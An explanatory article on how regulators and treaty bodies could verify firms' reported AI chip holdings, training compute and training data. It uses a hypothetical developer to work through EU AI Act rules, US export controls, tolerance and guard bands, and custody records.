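# Verifying reported AI compute and training data when the reporter may conceal

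## What is reported and how a report can be wrong

Verifying AI compute and training data means checking whether a reporter's declarations about them are true. The reporter may be an AI developer, a data-centre operator or a state. It declares the AI chips it holds, the computation it used to train a model, and the data the model learned from. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor or a treaty body, though treaty bodies for this purpose have so far only been proposed. Nobody can give exact figures for chips, computation or data, so the verifier has to allow some error, and a reporter can hide a deliberate misstatement within that margin.

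### One developer, three reports

Tarnfield, a hypothetical company, trains AI models, sells them in Europe and rents out spare chips. It files separate reports on chips, compute and data.

The chip report counts accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Tarnfield owns 76,000 accelerators, of which 60,000 are Nvidia H100s and 16,000 are newer chips that each match 2.5 H100s in total performance. Tarnfield files this as 100,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion can be disputed because a newer chip's advantage over the H100 varies with the number format and the kind of work.

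The compute report gives the total of floating-point operations (FLOP), single sums or multiplications on numbers with a decimal point, that went into a model. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at its peak in the usual format for training, and real work achieves only a share of the peak, the utilisation. Tarnfield trained its main model on half its fleet for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at a utilisation of 40%:

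50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The data report measures text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. The model was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Dataset composition is the share that came from each source. Tarnfield declares 60% crawled web pages, 15% code, 10% text licensed from publishers, 10% synthetic text generated by other models, and 5% text from its own users.

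These figures constrain one another. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per token for each parameter, or adjustable number in the model. Tarnfield's model has 1.3 trillion parameters, and 6 × 1.3 trillion × 20 trillion again comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer that lies about its tokens therefore has to lie about its parameters or its compute as well. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists checking whether separate measurements agree as a possible verification method. This check cannot verify the composition of the data, because Tarnfield could replace its licensed text with the same number of tokens from pirated books without changing the FLOP.

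### Which reports the law demands at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring the compute and data reports. Under *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once a general-purpose model, one that can handle a wide range of tasks, meets the test for "systemic risk", or once the provider learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the total before a large run begins and to give notice then if the estimate meets the threshold. Tarnfield's notice was therefore due before its run passed the threshold on the sixth day. The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and describes the method, and the Commission accepts an error of 30%.

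Deciding what counts towards the total takes some judgement, and two careful engineers could apply the guidelines to the same logs and disagree. Providers include the computation used to generate synthetic data that they keep private, including discarded samples. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Providers may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments that only informed the staff, and the training of a larger model that they distilled into the new one. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

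*Article 53*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires fuller documentation. Providers must keep a technical file, hand it over on request, and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents of the file, and the *Model Documentation Form* that goes with the EU's voluntary code of practice turns that list into a form to fill in. For the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a provider enters the training compute and the number of tokens to at least two significant figures, and the training time, in days of use for each type of chip, to at least one. At one significant figure, Tarnfield's 4.5 million H100-days could properly appear as 5 million, which is 11% too many. National authorities get the compute only to its order of magnitude.

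The file has no box for two of Tarnfield's figures, the share of its training data that came from each source and the number of chips it owns. Providers only tick the kinds of source they used (web crawling, user data, private datasets from third parties and so on) and describe the data in general terms. Providers that release a model openly and free of charge do not have to produce the file if the model poses no systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

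The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It may request information, evaluate a model itself, demand corrective measures up to a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It says it still tries informal "technical compliance dialogues" first and keeps the formal powers for cases where those fall short. Its right to inspect premises is less clear. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes inspections of premises and interviews, but only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises alone, such as a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model. To check a provider's compute figure, the Office can clearly examine documents and the model.

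The first requests for information went out in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to the 29th and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, who writes as a representative of model providers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th and gives their title as "Simple request for information". The mild title may not mean much, since Mondaq says a provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks the full fine. One set of requests concerned safety and security. The other, larger set concerned missing reports rather than suspect figures, and went to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. In October the Commission was still reviewing the answers, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*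 (2026), which adds that the requests do not prove any breach.

US export law covers reports on chips, and it recently reduced the duty to report. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, opened an easier route for trusted foreign data centres, called the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation. Operators that used it had to report to BIS every six months. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the reports included the current inventory of eligible items, when they arrived and who received them, which is close to Tarnfield's chip report. BIS had little other information of this kind. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's licence applications and export filings show total shipments over time, but not what is in a building today. BIS may also review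 the shipping papers, but Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically it does so.

BIS abolished the authorisation on 19 November 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), which removed the legal basis for the six-monthly inventories. The new rule is more about customers than stock. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre vetted its customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

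The rule does provide for one regular report. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the report is filed. Lawyers disagree about who must file it. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients must report every month, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the duty on the exporter, reexporter or transferor. The difference matters to a verifier because a seller knows what it shipped, but only the recipient knows what is still there. Malaysia may go further on its own. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

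### Four faults

An honest error is the least serious fault in a report. Somebody at Tarnfield might list 400 dead chips that have gone back to the manufacturer, a log might be missing a weekend of records, or an engineer might overestimate utilisation before training has started. Such mistakes can make a reported figure too high or too low, and they are common enough that a verifier that punished them all would end up punishing every reporter.

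Shading is a deliberate error that the reporter keeps small enough to pass. Suppose Tarnfield knows that a second, smaller model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but chooses an estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴. The true value is within the Commission's 30% margin of that estimate, so the size of the error does not show that it was deliberate. The Commission wants the provider's best judgement, but only Tarnfield knows that this estimate is not its best judgement. The estimate is also below 10²⁵, so Tarnfield sends no notice and the Commission has no figure to test.

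A falsified declaration falls outside any tolerance and usually needs false records to support it. Tarnfield reports 120,000 H100-equivalents, 20,000 more than it owns, and writes a matching inventory with invented serial numbers for the chips that do not exist. Because these records are specific, the verifier can check them by picking a line in the inventory and asking to see the chip. A forger can respond with fake hardware. US prosecutors allege, in a case against three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, that dummy servers stood in for machines already smuggled to China.

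A report that omits something may still be correct in everything it includes. All the chips on Tarnfield's list exist and work, but another 20,000 sit in a building that the list leaves out, and checking the list will not find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme for a possible treaty on the distinction between false descriptions and omissions. One half tests whether declared uses of compute were as the reporter described them. The other looks for undeclared uses, either in known data centres whose time is not fully accounted for or in data centres that nobody has mentioned. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may designate a model that nobody notified, but only once it "becomes aware" of the model, and the article does not specify how that would happen.

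It is rarely possible to tell from a single wrong figure whether the error was honest or deliberate. A series of wrong figures is better evidence, because honest errors tend to fall in both directions while deliberate ones favour the reporter. It is still weak evidence, since an honest company that uses one wrong conversion factor will also make errors in a consistent direction.

### Who gains from a wrong figure

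A provider has an incentive to understate its compute when the true figure would trigger legal duties. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider in the EU must evaluate its model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The incentive is strongest when the true figure is just above the threshold. If Tarnfield understated the compute for its main model by 30%, it would still declare 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, eleven times the threshold, and the duties would still apply. The same understatement would put its smaller model below the threshold, and Tarnfield would avoid all of these duties for that model.

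Export rules depend on smaller fractions. The 750 H100s that trigger the new American licence are 0.75% of Tarnfield's fleet, so a verifier that accepted differences of 1% could miss a restricted customer. Small omissions matter for copyright too. Half a percent of Tarnfield's training data is 100 billion tokens, or about a million books at 100,000 tokens each, and a developer that copied them without permission has a strong reason to leave them out of its report.

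Other reporters want to overstate the figure. A company may do so to raise money or to rank among the leaders. A state may do so if it expects a treaty to cap each party at a fraction of its present holdings, because a higher starting figure would give it a higher cap. Diversion also leads to overstatement, because a data centre operator that has secretly resold chips must pretend to still have them, and may use dummy servers to do so.

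Overstating one item can also hide another. If Tarnfield claims that its main run used 60,000 chips when it used 50,000, theFALSE claim accounts for the other 10,000, and Tarnfield can secretly use them for 90 days. At 40% utilisation they deliver 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for an undeclared model at three times the EU threshold. A verifier that looked only for figures that were too low would miss this.

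### Detection and false alarms

Suppose a verifier estimates the size of Tarnfield's fleet independently, for example from its electricity use, and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds the reported number by more than a set amount. The estimate's error varies randomly from one measurement to the next. Assume the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5,000 chips, so about two in three estimates fall within 5,000 chips of the true number. The detection probability is the chance that this check flags a report that is false by a given amount. The false-alarm rate, shown in the top row of the table, is the chance that it flags an honest report.

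| Chips Tarnfield hides | One estimate, alarm at 10,000 | One estimate, alarm at 5,000 | Average of four estimates, alarm at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest report) | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 20,000 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

With a single estimate, the verifier can catch more cheating only by accepting more false alarms. Lowering the alarm threshold from 10,000 chips to 5,000 catches far more of the reporters who hide 10,000, but it also flags one in six honest reporters. Better measurement avoids this tradeoff. Averaging four independent estimates halves the random error, so the verifier can keep the false-alarm rate low and still catch nearly everyone who hides 10,000 chips.

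Averaging does not reduce systematic error, which pushes every measurement the same way. If the verifier overestimates each chip's power draw by 5%, all its estimates come out about 5,000 chips too low. Its chance of catching 10,000 hidden chips drops from 98% to about 50%, and a hundred more estimates made with the same assumption would not improve it. A reporter that learns of this error before the verifier does can hide 5,000 chips with no more risk of being flagged than an honest company would face from an unbiased verifier. If the verifier underestimates power draw instead, it wrongly flags about half of all honest reporters.

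## Setting the tolerance band

Before a verifier compares Tarnfield's report with its own estimate, it has to decide how large a difference it will accept. The word "tolerance" is confusing here because people use it for the measurement's uncertainty, the deviation a rule permits, and the value at which the verifier acts.

Uncertainty depends on the measurement method, and legislation cannot change it. The electricity estimate of Tarnfield's fleet, for example, has a standard deviation of 5,000 chips. The permitted deviation is a political choice. A treaty might cap Tarnfield at 100,000 H100-equivalents, or let its inventory be wrong by 500. The action value is the measured result at which the verifier stops accepting the report and opens an inquiry, so it marks the edge of the tolerance band. The verifier can set it at the legal limit or some distance away, called the guard band.

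### Guard bands and who bears the risk

The standard guide to guard bands is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), known as JCGM 106, from the JCGM, the international committee that writes guidance on measurement. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) is the same guide under another number. The guide contrasts "consumer's risk", the risk of accepting an item that breaks the specification, with "producer's risk", the risk of rejecting an item that meets it. In AI verification, the reporter is the producer, and the consumers are the public or the other parties to a treaty.

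Suppose the treaty cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and the verifier relies on the same electricity estimate.

| Verifier acts when its estimate exceeds | Chance of flagging an operator with exactly 100,000 | Chance of flagging an operator with 110,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 91,800 | 95% | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 98% |
| 108,200 | 5% | 64% |

At an action value of 108,200 chips, the verifier wrongly accuses almost no one, but an operator 10,000 chips over the cap has more than a one in three chance of passing. At 91,800, the operator bears the risk of error instead, and would have to shrink its fleet to about 83,600 chips to lower the chance of a false alarm to 5%. With no guard band, an operator exactly at the cap has an even chance of being flagged.

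The right action value depends largely on what the verifier does after a flag. It can be low if the verifier only asks for more records, because a false alarm then does little harm. But the verifier should be nearly certain before it imposes a fine or alleges a treaty breach.

Guard bands can be very wide when the measurement is poor. LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, a summary of guidance for chemical laboratories, describes a contaminant with a legal limit of 2 nanograms per gram. The laboratory must be 95% sure of a breach before declaring one, and its measurement is so uncertain that it acts only above 3.6. A sample that measures 3.3 therefore passes. If the laboratory assumes its errors are normally distributed rather than skewed, the threshold drops to about 3.2 and the same sample fails. AI verifiers should expect reporters to argue about such assumptions.

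They can borrow only so much from metrology. The guide covers both single items and long runs of similar items, and the long-run calculation needs an assumption about how the items vary. Such an assumption is reasonable for resistors, whose resistance does not depend on the published acceptance limit, but Tarnfield can read the limit and choose a figure just inside it.

### The Commission's 30%

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. Because the 30% is measured from the reported figure, a report of 10 units covers true values from 7 to 13. For a given true value, the report can be as low as 77% of the truth or as high as 143%, so the margin is wider for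 over-reporting than for under-reporting.

This matters most around the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate of 7.7 × 10²⁴ is compatible with a true value just over the threshold (1.001 × 10²⁵), and an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵ with one just under it (9.8 × 10²⁴). Any estimate between those two, a range of nearly a factor of two, is compatible with true values on both sides of the threshold. A model trained with up to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could pass with an estimate below the threshold.

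A value within the 30% margin is compatible with the estimate but may still be unlikely, and the guidelines do not attach a probability to the margin. If it means that 95% of estimates fall within the margin, as engineers often intend, a provider that honestly estimates 7.7 × 10²⁴ has about a 2% chance of being over the threshold. If it means one standard deviation, the chance is 16%.

The European Commission says a provider should compare its estimate with the threshold without any guard band. If Tarnfield's estimate is lower, it must still monitor its actual and expected compute throughout training and the rest of the model's life, and give notice once it learns that the total has passed the threshold or will pass it. Tarnfield must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. If the Commission later designates a model that Tarnfield failed to notify it about, the duties apply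 from the moment the model met the test, not from the designation.

The guidelines do not settle whether an error within the 30% margin is a defence. Suppose Tarnfield had honestly estimated 9.5 × 10²⁴ for the smaller model, and the AI Office later established that the true figure was 1.2 × 10²⁵. The estimate was within the margin, but the presumption in the AI Act depends on the compute that Tarnfield actually used. Tarnfield could argue that it had no duty to notify before it knew the true figure, and the Commission could answer that it would have known with better monitoring. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises a case-by-case assessment, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

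It is also unclear whether the margin should stay at 30% once training is over. The Commission justifies it partly by the difficulty of estimating compute before a run is complete, but sets no smaller margin for the final figure. Because providers may use any method, Tarnfield could try two, get 9.5 × 10²⁴ from one and 1.2 × 10²⁵ from the other, and keep the lower. Only the words "best judgement" rule this out, and the AI Office would need Tarnfield's working papers to show that Tarnfield had not used its best judgement.

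Overestimates hurt the provider. With an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵, Tarnfield must notify the Commission even though the true value may be below the threshold. It can argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold. But Tarnfield has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

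The margins grow when a rule uses a ratio. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third as much compute as the original training. If both figures could each be wrong by up to 30%, then when the estimated ratio is exactly one third, the true ratio could be anywhere from 18% to 62%.

A guard band could close the gap at 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Commission asked for notice whenever an estimate reached 7.7 × 10²⁴, providers whose estimates were within the margin would give notice of every model that reached 10²⁵. They would also give notice of some models that took as little as 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That seems a modest burden if notice is all they have to give and the heavier duties still start at 10²⁵.

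### Why 1% can be too much

A percentage tolerance lets large reporters hide more compute than small ones. One percent of a fleet of 100,000 H100s is 1,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year, enough to train an undeclared model above the EU threshold. An operator with a million H100s could hide 10,000 and reach the threshold in a month, while a firm with 2,000 could hide 20 and would need 40 years to reach it.

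The 30% margin on compute has the same weakness. Tarnfield reports 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its main model, so within that margin it could hide 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly five times the threshold.

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' accounts of their nuclear material, sets its detection goals in kilograms. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects the accounts of such plants to have a standard deviation of about 1%, which at Rokkasho would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even with an error that small in percentage terms, inspectors could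 not tell from the accounts whether enough plutonium for a bomb was missing, so they also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent checks.

A verifier of AI chips can likewise start from the amount of compute that would matter and work back to a number of chips. The calculation needs a time limit, because even one chip would eventually reach any total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), part of the collection of studies for the Commission, reports that training runs are unlikely to last longer than a year. If the concern is an undeclared model of 10²⁵ FLOP, the chip limit is about 800 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation, and for 10²⁴ FLOP it is 80. These limits are the same for Tarnfield and for an operator ten times its size.

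More frequent inspections would not justify a looser limit, because chips hidden inside the tolerance band pass every inspection, whether yearly or monthly, and keep computing in between.

A significant quantity of compute would need regular revision, probably downwards, because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls as developers improve their algorithms and data. Plutonium differs in that the physics of a bomb does not change, although critics of the IAEA have long argued that a skilled designer needs less than 8 kg.

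### Absolute limits in a draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out possible absolute limits for AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. No state has adopted their draft, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

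The figure of 16 comes from the limits on training. At 50% utilisation, and in an 8-bit number format that doubles an H100's speed, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. A cheat could therefore use undeclared chips to exceed the monitoring threshold undetected, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. These times are sensitive to the assumptions. In the 16-bit format and at 40% utilisation, as in Tarnfield's figures, the same chips need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP.

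Scher and colleagues think very few hobbyists would break the rule by accident, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They are less confident about detection and call their numbers best guesses. They think verifiers could find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The limit of 16 is well below the size of cluster they expect verifiers to find reliably.

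For Tarnfield, 16 chips are 0.016% of the fleet. No estimate from electricity use could detect so small a difference, so a verifier would have to count chips by serial number. The draft makes this easier by ruling out some innocent explanations for missing chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors have overseen their destruction, so Tarnfield could not explain a gap of 400 chips by saying it had returned them to the manufacturer.

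The gap between the two main training thresholds works as a guard band. Developers must report a run, and inspectors must approve it, at one hundredth of the size at which it becomes illegal. A 30% error near 10²⁴ would still matter for the ban, but it could not hide the run from inspectors, as it can at the EU's single threshold. The drawback is having to monitor many runs that nobody considers dangerous today.

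A limit on the size of each cluster does not restrict the number of clusters. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips add up to 1,008 H100s, more than the 800 that could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The draft forbids states from splitting up clusters to evade the rule, but a verifier that finds one small group cannot tell from its size whether there are sixty-two more. The verifier would also need a limit on the total across clusters.

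### Leaving out the small items

A tolerance can also let developers leave some items uncounted. Erben and colleagues proposed that developers could omit minor training techniques from their detailed accounts if those techniques together used less than 20% of the total compute. The developer would certify that the omissions stayed below this limit and keep records in case the authority asked for them.

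Their main reason is administrative. Detailed tracking costs money, and they want regulators to concentrate on the large items. They got the 20% figure by rounding up the disagreement that remains between two common ways of estimating compute after the results are averaged. They also argue that even a doubling from 2 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

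The argument from measurement noise is weak. Noise can push an estimate up or down, while an omission always lowers it, so the two do not cancel and can add up. If Tarnfield left out 20% of its compute and then used the full 30% margin on the rest, it could report 6.2 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 10²⁵. The wide gaps between thresholds also don't help a regulator with a model close to one of them. Tarnfield would still have to measure the minor items at least roughly to certify that they took less than 20%, so the rule would save less work than it seems to.

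Erben and colleagues did recognize the danger that a technique using little compute can change a model a great deal. Their example is Tülu 405B, an open model whose developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. They estimate that this took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. Such methods can noticeably improve particular abilities, so Erben and colleagues would let the authority demand a full count of any technique that it considered risky, however little compute it used. The authority could use that power only if it knew about the technique, which is difficult if the developer may leave it out of the report.

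The Commission did not adopt the 20% rule in its guidelines. Its exceptions depend on the kind of computation, not on the amount.

### Wide bands or narrow ones

The most practical argument for a wide band is the burden of precise reporting. Erben and colleagues note that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so a separate log for every chip would be unwieldy, and they suggest that regulators accept averages. A tight check of compute may also require developers to disclose the size of the model and its dataset, which they treat as trade secrets. Even a careful developer can only approximate its compute, because drivers and software optimisations affect how many operations a chip actually performs.

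These arguments are much stronger before training than after it. Before training, a developer has to guess its utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. Afterwards it has the logs, and Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts because compute is so expensive. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, a simple estimate and a detailed calculation differed by only about 6%, and hardware failures lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%. This is one well-documented model, and other developers may not be able to match it, but it suggests that 30% is generous for a final figure. Much of the remaining doubt is about what counts as training, and a clearer counting rule would reduce that doubt better than a wider band would.

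Confidentiality is a reason to limit who sees the figures, but a weak reason to make them less precise for the verifier, because a competitor can work out roughly how many parameters the model has even from rounded compute and token counts. The EU's documentation form already gives the AI Office finer figures than it gives national authorities.

Honest error sets a minimum width for the band. A verifier that makes the band narrower than its own uncertainty will flag honest reporters so often that it may stop taking its own alarms seriously. The amount of hidden compute that could do harm sets a maximum. For Tarnfield's fleet, no band meets both limits. A verifier that estimates chip counts from electricity use needs a margin of 8,200 chips to keep false alarms at 5%, but 800 hidden chips could train a model above the EU threshold in a year. Unless the verifier finds a better way to count,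 the parties will have to accept that several thousand chips could go undetected.

A verifier might also keep its action value secret so that reporters couldn't aim for the edge of the band. But according to LabRulez, laboratories are supposed to define and document their decision rules in advance, and a reporter facing a fine would reasonably want the same protection. As a compromise, the verifier could deposit the rule with a court or an independent body before the reports arrive and disclose it only if a case is disputed.

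Data shares need separate treatment because a percentage of a share is different from a percentage point. For Tarnfield's crawled web pages, an allowance of two percentage points either way would cover disputes over whether a programming tutorial is code or prose. But two percentage points of 20 trillion tokens is 400 billion tokens, or about four million books. A relative margin doesn't work for a source that Tarnfield says it did not use, such as pirated books, because 30% of zero is zero and ordinary web pages contain stray passages from those books. For such a source, the verifier needs a limit set in tokens, high enough to allow accidental copies but too low to allow a deliberate collection.

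The table applies this reasoning to Tarnfield. The values are illustrations, and no regime has adopted the set.

| Reported figure | Suitable form of tolerance | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Absolute number, equal for all operators | 800 H100-equivalents | Hidden chips are equally powerful in a large fleet and a small one |
| Compute, forecast before training | Percentage, with a guard band below the legal threshold | 30%, with notice due from 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Utilisation is still a guess |
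| Compute, final figure | Smaller percentage with an absolute ceiling | 10%, but at most 10²⁵ FLOP | Logs exist, and a percentage of a very large run could cover a second model |
| Share of a large data source | Percentage points | 2 points either way | Honest people classify documents differently |
| Data from a restricted source, or one declared unused | Absolute number of tokens | 1 billion tokens, about 10,000 books | A small share of a large dataset can hold a whole library |

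## Requiring records that can be checked

Comparing Tarnfield's list of serial numbers with a list held by somebody else can reveal 800 missing chips, which an estimate from electricity use cannot do in a fleet that large. A chain of custody is the linked records of who held a chip or a dataset, when, and what they did to it. If Tarnfield records that a server arrived, the firm that built it should have a record of sending it. To invent a server, Tarnfield would have to forge the builder's record too, or persuade the builder to lie.

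### The custody chain for chips

| Step | Record | Who keeps it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Number of working chips from each batch of wafers | Chip factory | The chip designer that paid for them |
| Packaging, which joins the chip to its memory | Serial number of each finished accelerator | Packaging firm | The memory supplier, from its sales |
| Server assembly | List of the accelerators in each server | Server builder | The chip designer, from its sales |
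| Distribution | Invoice, export filing, bill of lading (the carrier's description of the shipment) | Distributor or reseller | The carrier and customs |
| Data centre | Receiving report, inventory, rack map | Operator | The carrier, or the landlord of a rented building |
| Repair | Serial numbers of the failed chip and its replacement | Operator | The manufacturer, from its warranty records |
| Resale | Contract and transfer form | Seller | The buyer |
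| Destruction | Certificate with serial numbers | Recycler | An inspector who watched |

With these records a verifier can draw up a stock balance, as an auditor would for a warehouse. Suppose Tarnfield began the year with 60,700 accelerators, received 16,000, returned 400 that had failed and sold 300. That leaves the 76,000 it reports. The server builder can confirm the deliveries, the manufacturer the returns and the buyer the sale. Clerks still mistype serial numbers, but the balance has no measurement noise, so even a gap of ten chips needs an explanation. The opening figure is harder to verify. If record-keeping only began this year, no counterpart can confirm that figure, and somebody has to count the chips.

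Another party's records are more reliable when that party has no stake in the reporter's claims. A carrier usually doesn't care whether Tarnfield's inventory is right, whereas the buyer of a smuggled chip has as much reason to lie as the seller. Records of resale and destruction are less reliable because the reporter picks the other party and can choose one with a reason to lie.

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could trace a random sample of exported chips through the paperwork. The auditor compares the parties, quantities and destinations on the export licence with those on the invoice, the purchase order and the export filing. The auditor then checks that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the receiving warehouse's log. Sampling from Tarnfield's inventory can expose invented entries, but only sampling from the manufacturer's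 sales records can reveal a chip that Tarnfield received and left off its list.

Chips become harder to trace once they reach resellers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, but these typically sell to resellers, many of them small firms around the world. Under US law, a manufacturer is not responsible for what happens after a resale unless it had "knowledge" of the planned diversion, though it may not ignore warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that nobody could follow every chip, and that the checks are most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and companies can obscure their ownership. They think that on its own it would work only against actors of low to moderate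 sophistication.

That rating seems fair for papers the reporter hands over. A verifier is better off getting the carrier's copy directly from the carrier, since a forger would then have to alter records on someone else's computer.

### The custody chain for training data

| Step | Record | Who keeps it | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Address and time of each page collected, receipt for each download | Developer or crawling contractor | Websites, from their server logs |
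| Licence | Contract and list of the works delivered | Developer | The publisher |
| Filtering | Filter code, token counts before and after | Developer | Nobody, unless the verifier runs the code again |
| Deduplication | List of the copies removed | Developer | Nobody, unless the verifier runs the code again |
| Mixing | Weight of each source in the final mixture | Developer | Nobody |
| Batches fed to the model | Order of the passages, and the random seed behind it | Developer | A cloud provider, for the time and volume of data read, if the developer rents its chips |

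Few of the rows after the second have a counterpart. Unlike a chip, a file can be in many places at once. The operator of a pirate library is unlikely to help with an audit, and even a publisher that delivered a million articles to Tarnfield cannot tell whether Tarnfield trained on them once, five times or never.

For most of the data chain, then, the best available substitute for the missing counterpart is an earlier version of the developer's own record, secured so that the developer cannot change it unnoticed.

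### Committing before the draw

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file completely changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose Tarnfield's dataset had only four passages: a web page, some code, a licensed article and a synthetic text. Tarnfield hashes each passage. It then joins the first two hashes and hashes the result, does the same with the last two, and joins and hashes the two results. The final hash, called the root, is Tarnfield's commitment to the whole dataset. To show later that the licensed article was the third passage, Tarnfield hands over the article, the hash of the fourth passage and the combined hash of the first two. The verifier can then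 recompute the root and compare it with the root it received earlier, without seeing the other three passages.

The method also works at full size. If Tarnfield splits its 20 trillion tokens into 20 billion passages of about 1,000 tokens, it needs only 35 hashes, or about a kilobyte, to prove that one passage belongs to the tree. Tarnfield should add a secret random number to each passage before hashing it, because otherwise anyone who sees a hash could test guesses about the text behind it. It should also hash each passage together with its source, licence and token count, so that it cannot later relabel a web page as licensed text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses Merkle commitments in this way to bind a dataset to its sources, licences and preprocessing.

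Tarnfield digitally signs the root with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so Tarnfield cannot later disown the root. The signature does not establish the date, because Tarnfield can write any date it likes before signing. To prove that the root existed by a given time, Tarnfield must either send it to an outside party that adds the time and signs both, or publish it somewhere Tarnfield cannot edit.

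Now suppose that half a percent of the dataset, or 100 million passages, comes from pirated books that Tarnfield has labelled as licensed. The verifier wants to draw 1,000 passages at random and ask the publishers about them. About five will come from the pirated books.

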